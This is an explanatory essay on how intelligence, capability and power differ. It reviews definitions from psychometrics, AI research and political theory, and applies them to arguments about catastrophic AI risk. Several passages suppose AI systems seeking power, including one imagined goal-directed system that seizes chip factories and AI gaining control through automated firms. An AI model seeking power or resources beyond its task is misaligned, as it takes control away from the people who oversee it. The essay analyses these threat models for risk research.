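# Intelligence, capability and power: what each means and why they come apart

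## Three terms and why they are confused

Intelligence, capability and power all describe what a person, an organisation or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Intelligence is how well someone reasons, learns or remembers. Capability is the ability to do particular tasks, such as translating a contract or landing an aircraft. Power is the ability to get results in the world, so it depends on money, position and other people's cooperation as well as on mental ability. The three often increase together, and people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. This causes problems in debates about dangerous AI, where the usual argument is that machines more intelligent than people will become more powerful than people. Those who make this argument often leave out the steps between.

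In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes conflating the two himself. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person in history. He grants that such people are competent and clever, but people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, are not picturing a more extreme head of state.

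The word "ability" in Patel's definition of intelligence is a problem because it can include power that comes from a person's position. A president can get a road built or a general dismissed, and each counts as achieving a goal, but most of that ability comes from the office. Read literally, the definition implies that a politician becomes vastly more intelligent on inauguration day and loses the gain when the term ends, though nothing in the politician's head has changed on either date.

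Patel's definition is very close to the best-known one in AI research, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It appears in their early paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still quotes it as one of the main candidates. Legg and Hutter (2007) touched on a version of Patel's puzzle in *Universal Intelligence*, when they discussed tests for animals. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, they wrote, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Their own definition makes the puzzle less serious because it requires success in many environments, not just the one an agent happens to occupy. But its wording is still close to how other researchers define power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek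 Power* (2019), a mathematical treatment of when goal-directed systems would seek power, defines it as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Its examples are money, which helps with most goals, and a physically restrained person, who has little power. Both examples are about circumstances, not how well anyone thinks.

Patel also considers a narrower definition, which reserves "intelligence" for handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This definition no longer counts a president's office as part of the president's intelligence, but it makes intelligence a poor guide to who holds power. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with this kind of intelligence than with height. He offers no data, and even if he is right, intelligence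 could still be one of several inputs to power. He attributes a president's power to trust and to authority, which is power that rests on others accepting an agent's right to decide. He expects AI to gain power in a similarly social way, through automated firms that outcompete everyone else rather than through a single mind that outthinks them.

Some AI safety researchers prefer the term "capabilities" to "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk, with good reason. Many people take "intelligence" to imply consciousness or human feeling, or associate it with mathematics when the dangerous skill may be closer to politics. People can also argue indefinitely about whether a machine truly understands anything, even when its behaviour is easy to observe.

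But "capability" is ambiguous too. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" for actions such as executing code or altering an agent's permissions. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, counts every behaviour a system could exhibit among its "absolute capabilities", even if its current environment gives it no opportunity to exhibit it. The strength of a robot arm is also a capability, though nobody would call it a mental one. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) points out another ambiguity. "Jian can hit a home run" may be true while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false, and the claim that OpenAI's model GPT-4 can pass the bar exam uses "can" in the first, looser sense. In any of these senses, a system can have a capability for persuasion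 even if nobody important is listening to it.

### Working definitions

A plumber visiting a flat without hot water can illustrate all the terms. She is an *agent*, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions to pursue goals. The firm that employs her is also an agent.

Her *intelligence* is all of her cognitive abilities together, and it excludes her body, resources and position. A *cognitive ability* is a mental function such as reasoning, memory or perception. She uses several of these abilities to work out from a knocking sound which valve has stuck, and she would keep them if she lost her van or licence.

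*Capability* is what an agent can get done on a specified kind of task with specified tools, knowledge and time. The plumber can replace the valve within an hour if she has a wrench and the right part, but she probably can't do it with her bare hands. A claim about capability therefore has to state its conditions, which clears up most of the difficulty about Jian. For an AI model, the conditions include its *harness*, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act.

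An *actuator* is anything through which an agent's decisions change the physical world, such as the plumber's hands, a robot arm or a machine under the agent's control. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an agent in its current situation. The plumber's affordances include the key to the flat and an account at the parts supplier, and an AI system's might include a bank account or internet access. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide for policymakers, says that a system's capabilities have an absolute limit and that its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit.

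The starkest illustration comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A person with locked-in syndrome, a condition of near-total paralysis, has in their words "zero affordances" and cannot act on the world however intelligent he or she may be. This overstates the case a little, since many people with the condition can still move their eyes. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a whole memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. The correction makes the distinction sharper, if anything. Bauby could still compose a book in his head, and whether anyone would ever read it depended on one eyelid and a patient listener. (Bengio and colleagues count every possible action as part of an agent's affordances. It is more useful here to keep actuators separate, because an AI system can easily have a bank account and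 no arm.)

The listener is part of an agent's *embedding*, its place in institutions and relationships, which determines who listens to it, obeys it or depends on it. The plumber's embedding includes her licence and a landlord who trusts her quotes. In machine learning, the word has an unrelated meaning, a list of numbers that represents a word or an image.

*Power* is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about in its actual situation, given what others will do. The plumber has the power to restore the hot water tonight if the neighbours will let her shut off the building's supply for an hour. If they refuse, she has less power, even though her skills have not changed.

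### Two people of equal ability

Take two people whose cognitive abilities are identical. They reason equally well, remember as much, and read other people with the same skill. One of them holds the highest office in a country and the other has an ordinary job. Heads of state vary a good deal. In India and the United Kingdom the role is mostly ceremonial and somebody else heads the government, so suppose a presidential system in which one person does both. The two then differ in at least these respects:

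| | The head of state | The ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Briefings from ministries and the secret services | The news, the internet, what friends and colleagues know |
| Help with thinking | A large staff who draft, calculate and check | A laptop and some free evenings |
| Money | A strong say over public spending | A salary and some savings |
| Physical means | Soldiers, police and public works | Two hands, a car, whoever is affordable to hire |
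| Formal decisions | Signs laws and appoints officials | Votes, and signs contracts in her own name |
| Who takes her calls | Ministers, foreign leaders, editors | Family, friends, sometimes her employer |
| Constraints | A constitution, courts, a legislature, constant publicity | Ordinary law and very little publicity |

### From ability to outcome

A good idea leads to a result through a chain of links: cognitive abilities, tools and access, physical action, position, others' responses, and then the outcome. Each link can fail while the others hold. Suppose the ordinary person suspects that the dam above her town is about to give way. She may reason badly and misread the cracks. She may reason perfectly but have no access to the pressure readings that would confirm her suspicion. Even with the readings, she cannot open the sluice gates, because she does not control the motors. She also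 holds no office that would let her order an evacuation, and if the mayor orders one, the residents may stay at home. The head of state is better placed at most of these points, but she is no better placed to read the cracks, and people who distrust the government may ignore her as readily as they ignore the mayor.

The links are ordered for convenience. In practice, a position brings tools with it, and other people can supply a link that an agent lacks. Bengio and colleagues make this point about AI systems confined to the internet, noting that the leader of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely, with other people doing whatever requires hands. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a model that only produces text has few direct means of action but may still have substantial influence if people or software act on its outputs.

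Other writers have drawn similar chains. Apollo Research's runs from a system's capabilities and propensities through the affordances available to it, then to its behaviour and so to effects on the world. That suits an auditor who examines one system at a time, but it has no separate place for how other agents react once the system has behaved in a certain way. Sienicki and Sienicki come nearer to a full list. They write effective power as

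P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy (how far the system acts without supervision), r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, and k for coordination and coupling with other people and systems. The last symbol, η, covers the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They leave the function F unspecified and do not assume that more of any one factor means more risk, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It works as a checklist. It also helps to locate the main disagreement about superintelligence, which is largely about whether a high enough c would let a system acquire r, d and k for itself.

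Because intelligence does not guarantee capability, and capability does not guarantee power, an argument for catastrophic risk has to prove more than that a system will be very intelligent. A threat model describes how some harm would come about, so that people can find places to stop it. Someone who writes that a system will be very intelligent, and that humanity will therefore lose control, has not explained which accounts or machines the system would use, who would obey it, or why nobody would interfere in time. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for every step in such a pathway, and they warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence for the whole of it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly states as a distinct premise that an AI agent with superhuman capabilities would pose catastrophic risks if it valued power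 as a means to its ends. Power is often the vaguest term in the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that few who argue that AI will seek power discuss at any length what power is, and that a leading theorem on the subject defines power in a way that means an agent with a selfless desire to benefit humanity could seek it too. An analyst who watches only for intelligence can also miss the danger from less intelligent systems. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system with modest cognitive abilities may matter a great deal if enough organisations deploy it or if it occupies a critical operational role.

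## How intelligence is defined and measured

Defining intelligence as an agent's combined cognitive abilities doesn't settle how to measure it. Psychologists have usually tested the abilities separately and then examined how the scores correlate. Many AI researchers prefer to define intelligence as success in achieving goals, a definition that led Patel to name Stalin as the most intelligent person in history. More careful definitions of this kind avoid that result by excluding success due to the agent's circumstances.

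### Intelligence as a set of abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little obvious connection. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test and call it the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a smaller number of unobserved variables that would reproduce the correlations between tests. The simplest version has only one such variable, *g*, and a test's correlation with *g* is called its loading. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test has a loading of 0.6, the predicted correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

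*g* describes how people differ from one another, so researchers need a whole population to estimate it, and finding it doesn't show that a single thing in the brain causes it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a critique of the conclusions people draw from AI test scores, likewise argues that a factor loading records an association and does not identify a mechanism inside an AI system. Ilić and Gignac (2024), among others, have applied factor analysis to language models. Using 591 models and 12 tests, they found that the models' abilities correlate with one another and with the amount of computation used to train them. A common factor among models might therefore reflect little more than differences in training computation.

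The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the most widely used classification of human abilities. It has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned) in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests now follow it. One standard version, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, has 16 broad abilities, several of which involve the body (smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and motor control). So psychologists have sometimes included bodily abilities that AI researchers now want to keep separate from mental ones.

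AI researchers have their own long-running debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes with some surprise that this debate has mostly ignored the psychologists' work on general intelligence. The main exception is a proposal by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, which has 33 authors, among them Kevin McGrew, who helped to create the CHC model. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they adapt the CHC abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. They published these scores in October 2025:

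| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

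Each domain has narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the point for adaptation, which involves inferring an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback. It scored zero for memory storage, which means it could not reliably learn something, such as a person's name or the plot of a draft novel, one day and recall it later. It lost four points on retrieval because it made things up.

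These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the 2025 scores. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so it isn't an estimate for the best systems of late 2026. Grading also depends partly on judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give example questions instead of supplying a fixed test. They accept that different graders could reach different totals. The lack of a fixed test makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but it also makes small differences between scores hard to interpret.

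The ten domains leave out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to score the mind, not the equipment through which it senses and acts. The earlier working definitions also separate intelligence from physical means. The speed domain blurs this separation a little because it includes reaction time and how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. A slow network connection would lower both scores without making the system worse at thinking.

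Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not predict economic impact. It does not measure danger either, since they list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out cyberattacks on power grids. Such a system might have a low total score and still be a serious threat if its few strengths were the ones needed to cause harm.

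### Why the total depends on the arithmetic

GPT-5's domain scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is the published 57. The geometric mean of the same scores, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. An ordinary average lets a high mathematics score make up for having no long-term memory, which a geometric mean doesn't allow.

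Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two points on a continuous scale, using what mathematicians call the generalised mean:

AGI_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati averages the result over every p from −1 to 1, and on this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

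A zero score makes the formula break down when p is negative, so Fourati replaces any score below a floor of one millionth with the floor itself. He then reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, where a true zero would give 0. (He also starts from an ordinary average of 58% instead of 57%, which makes little difference.) The 16% depends on the choice of floor, and a floor a thousand times smaller would cut it to about 8% without any change in GPT-5's abilities. The 24% also depends on the floor, since it averages over results that do.

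As outside support for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2 than 58% is. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% in 2025. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human-level ability.

His hypothetical successor to GPT-5 has the same abilities except that long-term memory storage rises from 0 to 30. With the published scores, that raises the ordinary average from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to about 54. The choice of average therefore determines whether the change looks like a very large leap in intelligence or a barely noticeable one.

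Neither rule is correct for every purpose. Someone who cannot form new memories is severely impaired whatever their other talents, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that a system could score 90% on their own total with a zero for memory storage and still be badly limited. But some weaknesses have workarounds. Developers already give models very long inputs to make up for their lack of lasting memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and consider them a poor substitute for the missing ability. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which is sensible because the profile shows which weaknesses would need workarounds.

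*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes scoring each one separately, with no overall total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. For each faculty, the same tasks would be given to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the score would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. The profile would therefore show when a system beats the median person on nine faculties but does worse than most people on the tenth.

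So far this is a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that existing tests are not good enough to produce reliable profiles of real ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the project in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited outside researchers to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Social cognition matters particularly for arguments about power, since a system would have to understand people to gain power through them.

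The DeepMind framework also draws its boundaries differently, counting control of a body or robot as part of generation and omitting speed as a separate faculty because it depends partly on hardware. More importantly, Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A memory test can likewise become a test of internet search. In this report's terms, testing the whole system measures its capability with those tools. That capability is often more useful to know than what the model could do alone, but the test measures intelligence only if everyone in the comparison has the same tools. Burnell and colleagues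 ask for this in the human baselines.

### Intelligence as success in achieving goals

Legg and Hutter turned their definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the agent has done and observed so far.
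- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards determine what counts as success there.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that would generate it.
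- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which shrinks quickly as complexity grows. An environment that takes a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes a 20-bit program counts for about a millionth.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's intelligence.

The formula separates the agent, π, from the environment, μ. The agent only picks actions, and the environment determines what those actions do. If a president's signature sends ten thousand soldiers across a border, that effect is part of μ. The presidency is therefore one environment among infinitely many, and the formula evaluates every agent in it, so holding the office does not raise a president's score.

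Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that generates an environment. The weights are a deeper problem, because they depend on the program's length, which varies with the programming language, or more precisely the theoretical computer that runs it, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that this choice can change the ranking of agents so much that the measure becomes subjective. The formula covers every computable environment, but it has a more extreme version of the AGI score's problem, which is that somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

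In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a different correction, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the world towards outcomes that the agent prefers. Yudkowsky measures it by ranking the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and calculating what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. "Cross-domain" excludes narrow specialists. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human can learn from both. "Efficient" means dividing the optimization by the resources used, so an agent gets less credit for a result that took a vast amount of computing or money.

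Dividing by resources stops a president from looking like a genius because of a large budget, but it can overcorrect. Suppose a woman achieves 6 bits of optimization in her private life with one assistant, and 12 bits as president with a thousand. Her score per assistant falls from 6 to 0.012. This is Patel's inauguration-day problem in reverse, and it arises because extra resources usually bring diminishing returns. There is also no obvious way to convert computing time, money and other people's labour into a single unit, and a president uses all three at once. Division works best when the agents have similar resources.

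In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen before. He argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training examples. A chess program may beat the world champion and still be unable to learn draughts. In simplified form, his formula takes the skill a system reaches on each task, gives more weight to tasks that demand more generalisation, divides by prior knowledge plus experience, and averages over a range of tasks.

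His puzzles apply this idea by showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so knowing many facts gives a solver less of an advantage. Chollet's approach would also discount the knowledge that heads of state gain in office, which Yudkowsky's might fail to account for. A president with ten years in office knows which minister to telephone and which general is bluffing. That knowledge makes her more effective, but it came from experience that an ordinary person never had the chance to get.

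This is a good reason to use Chollet's definition when asking how well a system learns, but not to ignore skill when asking what a system can do. A model that learned to write computer viruses from a billion examples is inefficient by his standard but just as able to write them. Hendrycks and colleagues take a middle position by counting knowledge of history and science as part of intelligence, with a separate domain for solving new problems.

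Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares a performance scale, the psychometric score and Chollet's measure, and concludes that they are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. He then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a common claim against several families of definition. The claim is that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported it only under a performance-based definition, not under the psychometric or skill-acquisition definitions. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so someone else needs to repeat the exercise. But it shows how two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent.

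### The swap test

The definitions based on success suggest a simple way to separate a person's intelligence from her position. Put both people in the same position, one after the other, and compare what they achieve. Then do the same in a different position. This is the *swap test*. Suppose an observer could count how many goals out of 100 each person would achieve, and suppose that the head of state and the ordinary person really are equally able:

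| | As head of state | In the ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| The current head of state | 80 | 10 |
| The ordinary person | 80 | 10 |

The two people in each column have the same number of goals, so the table shows no difference in intelligence between them. Position makes a difference of 70 goals for either person, as the columns in each row show. Patel's initial definition compares the head of state in office (80) with the ordinary person in her ordinary job (10) and attributes the whole gap to the head of state's mind.

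The test requires deciding what to swap. The office, staff, budget and secret briefings clearly belong to the position, while reasoning and memory belong to the person. Knowledge gained on the job is harder to place, because a new president would spend her first months learning what the old one already knew. A fair comparison would either give both the same time to learn the job or judge them on how fast they learned it, which brings in Chollet's correction. Loyalty is also hard to place, because some officials will obey whoever holds the office and others will obey only the person who appointed them. For the test to measure intelligence, the newcomer has to receive the same loyalty as the person she replaces. In real life she wouldn't, which is one reason elections and successions are poor experiments.

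Nobody can run this test cleanly on presidents, but it is much easier with AI systems. A developer can connect two models to the same harness, give them the same instructions and tools, and run each a thousand times from an identical starting point. When two models are tested in different setups, their scores may differ partly because of their positions.

### The objection that intelligence depends on context

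The swap test assumes that people keep their intelligence when they move from one position to another. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) rejects this assumption. It defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck, and argues that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context.

Barack and Jaegle begin their argument with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together have the disposition to light a bulb. Neither the battery alone nor any pair of the parts has this disposition, so it belongs to all three as a system. They then apply the same reasoning to people, adapting an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, needs to find a museum in Manhattan. With a notebook of directions, he gets there efficiently. Without it,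 he makes wrong turns but still arrives eventually, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. A man with the same illness who loses his phone in the woods cannot find his way back at all. Since the ability to navigate varies with the notebook and the streets, Barack and Jaegle conclude that it belongs to the man together with those things.

Barack and Jaegle consider the objection that a system's disposition can depend on something that is not part of the system. A plant, for example, needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody would call the carbon dioxide part of the plant. They therefore exclude anything that is necessary for every kind of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen is not part of the intelligent system, whereas the notebook is. They admit that this rule will not settle every case. Oddly, it also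 seems to make a notebook that holds directions, tennis tips and multiplication tables a weaker candidate for being part of Otto's intelligence than one that holds only directions, because the fuller notebook helps with more kinds of task.

Much of the disagreement disappears once intelligence and capability have separate names. What Otto can do with a notebook in Manhattan is a capability, and Barack and Jaegle are right that no one can describe it without mentioning the notebook and Manhattan. But Otto also has abilities of his own. He has to be able to read to use the notebook, and he can still read if he loses it.

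Barack and Jaegle also argue, more convincingly, that no single scale can rank every agent's intelligence. They compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Palaeolithic, with George, who works in an automated factory in the year 3000 and mostly pushes buttons. George produces far better tools than Fred with far less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world required. Barack and Jaegle point out that nobody knows whether Fred would do better than George if both had grown up in George's world. Fred succeeded partly because he could submit to years of harsh apprenticeship and had fine control of his hands, and neither might help him in an automated factory.

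Fred and George show how the swap test could give a less clear answer than it did for two people of equal ability. One person might do better as head of state and the other in the ordinary job, perhaps because one reasons well under pressure and the other works best alone. The test would then show two real differences in ability but no overall winner, unless somebody decided how much each position counts. Barack and Jaegle give a simpler version with two tasks, in which one agent scores 1 and 0 and another scores 0.5 on both. The ordinary average makes them equal, while the geometric mean puts the second agent ahead.

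They take this to mean that *g* measures only how people perform on tests in "classroom-like settings", and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. The first claim goes too far. If performance depended so heavily on the particular task, people's scores on very different tests would not correlate as reliably as they do, and *g* was meant to explain that correlation. The second claim depends mainly on what "general" means. If it means success at every possible task in every context, no human is generally intelligent either. Hendrycks and colleagues need only a list of abilities that educated adults have, and a machine could match all of them without being the best at everything.

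Barack and Jaegle agree with the defenders of measurement that a researcher who keeps the context fixed can compare agents on a particular set of tasks, and they say that such comparisons avoid their objection. This kind of comparison matters most here, and the swap test is an example of it. Their argument rules out a claim such as "this model is more intelligent than a head of state" that doesn't specify the tasks or the conditions under which the two would attempt them.

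## How power is defined and measured

Definitions of power have to include an agent's circumstances, which definitions of intelligence are meant to exclude, but they differ on which circumstances count. Philosophers and sociologists developed the older definitions of power with kings, officials and the rich in mind. Since 2005, AI researchers have added formulas that can assign a number to a position in a maze or a game and, if applied carefully, help explain the difference in power between a president and a citizen.

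### Classic definitions

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, he called instrumental, because people acquire them through their natural powers or through luck and then use them to acquire more. For Hobbes, then, intelligence is a kind of power, as money is. His list is a good inventory of means, but it doesn't show how much any of them will achieve, which depends on circumstances. Money, for example, is of little use to a millionaire adrift in a lifeboat.

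In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". This excludes a traveller who unknowingly carries a disease into a city, because she did not intend the effect. Russell also saw why power is hard to measure. If two artists both want to paint well and become rich, and one succeeds only in painting well and the other only in becoming rich, he thought there was no way to decide which had more power. He would rank two people with similar desires only if one achieved everything the other did and more. His definition also leaves out power that isn't used, such as that of a president who could dismiss a general but decides not to. Most later writers therefore treat power as a capacity that its holder may leave unused.

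The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will even against resistance, whatever that probability rests on. This definition is demanding because it makes power depend on opponents. A plumber who can shut off a building's water only if the neighbours agree does not meet it, even though she is able to restore the hot water. Weber thought the concept too shapeless for sociology, because almost any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to get his way. He preferred to study domination, the probability that particular people will obey a command.

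In a 1957 article, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition of power that students of politics quote most often. He wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He imagined a man standing on a street corner and commanding all the cars to drive on the right. The drivers would have done so anyway, so the man has no power over them. A policeman who orders traffic to turn where it normally goes straight does have power. Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities. If 5% of drivers would have turned anyway and 95% turn when the policeman signals, his power over them in this respect is 0.90. The power of the man on the corner is 0.

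### Power to, power over and ableness

Dahl's definition covers *power over*, which is getting other agents to do what they otherwise would not. Hobbes and Russell defined something wider, which philosophers call *power to*, the ability to bring about an outcome by any means. Power over other people is often the best way to get power to do things, but each can exist without much of the other. A farmer who can feed her family through the winter may have nobody to command. A president may order every official in the finance ministry to work for lower inflation, and inflation may rise even if they all obey.

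The difference matters because controlling people is only one way an AI could cause a catastrophe. A system that could release a pathogen would be dangerous even if it could not make anyone obey it.

Both kinds of power also depend on opportunity. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished ability from what he called *ableness*, which is the ability plus the opportunity to use it. A concert pianist on a train has the ability to play a sonata but lacks the ableness, because there is no piano. This resembles the difference between Jian's ability to hit a home run and his ability to hit one on the next pitch.

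Morriss thought that people ask about power for practical, moral and evaluative reasons, and that their reason affects whether they need to know about ability or ableness. Someone deciding whom to blame for a flood needs to know who was able to open the sluice gates that night, which rules out an engineer who had the skill but no key. Someone training a rescue team cares about ability, because the opportunities to use it will come later. A developer who asks what an AI model could do if somebody gave it internet access is also asking about ability. A security officer who asks what a particular running copy can do tonight is asking about ableness, and the answer may change when a colleague connects that copy to the company's email, even though the model stays the same. Ableness is close to the working definition of power, and it separates the head of state from the ordinary person of equal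 ability.

### Three kinds of power in arguments about AI

Many arguments for AI risk contain the premise that a capable system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that this premise is ambiguous because "power" can mean three different things.

*Resource control power*, the kind that makes people afraid of AI, is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity. Levinstein and Rushing count oxygen, money, lithium and the ability to direct other people's decisions as resources, but exclude anything that humans don't depend on. One of Jupiter's moons might be vital to some AI's plans, but controlling it would not give the AI control over humanity's future, whereas controlling all the iron on earth would.

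*Goal robust power* is being in a position to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. Two people are taking the bus to the airport, and only one of them has money for a taxi. She has more power than the other even if the bus runs perfectly, because she could still get there if it broke down. Chess players similarly take control of the centre in the opening, long before they can see how they will win. How robust a position is depends on the goal and on the agent's other abilities. Money is useful for most goals but not for becoming a monk, and a car makes someone more likely to get to work on time only if she can drive.

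*Goal agnostic power* is usefulness for a wide range of goals, judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. An agent has this power if the observer should expect it to get what it wants, whatever that turns out to be. The definition depends partly on what the observer knows, so two observers with different guesses about an agent's goals could disagree about its power even if they agree on what it can do.

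Levinstein and Rushing use the American presidency to show how much control over resources can differ from power in the goal agnostic and goal robust senses. A president controls more resources than anyone else on earth, and can affect carbon emissions, culture and the health of millions. But the job is a poor one for someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press. They therefore rate the position as only somewhat powerful in the goal agnostic sense, and whether it is powerful in the goal robust sense depends on what the president wants. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, they suggest, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president. A president can resign, so some of the options that the office closes are only postponed, but a baseball career can't be postponed for long, and a former president probably can't regain anonymity.

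These distinctions expose a gap in the argument for AI risk. We can easily predict that an AI system with a distant goal would seek robust plans, but it is much harder to predict that it would seek control over the resources people need. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. It needs a reliable supply of computer chips, so it might seize the factories. But it might instead leave the economy alone, having decided that a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips is the safest source.

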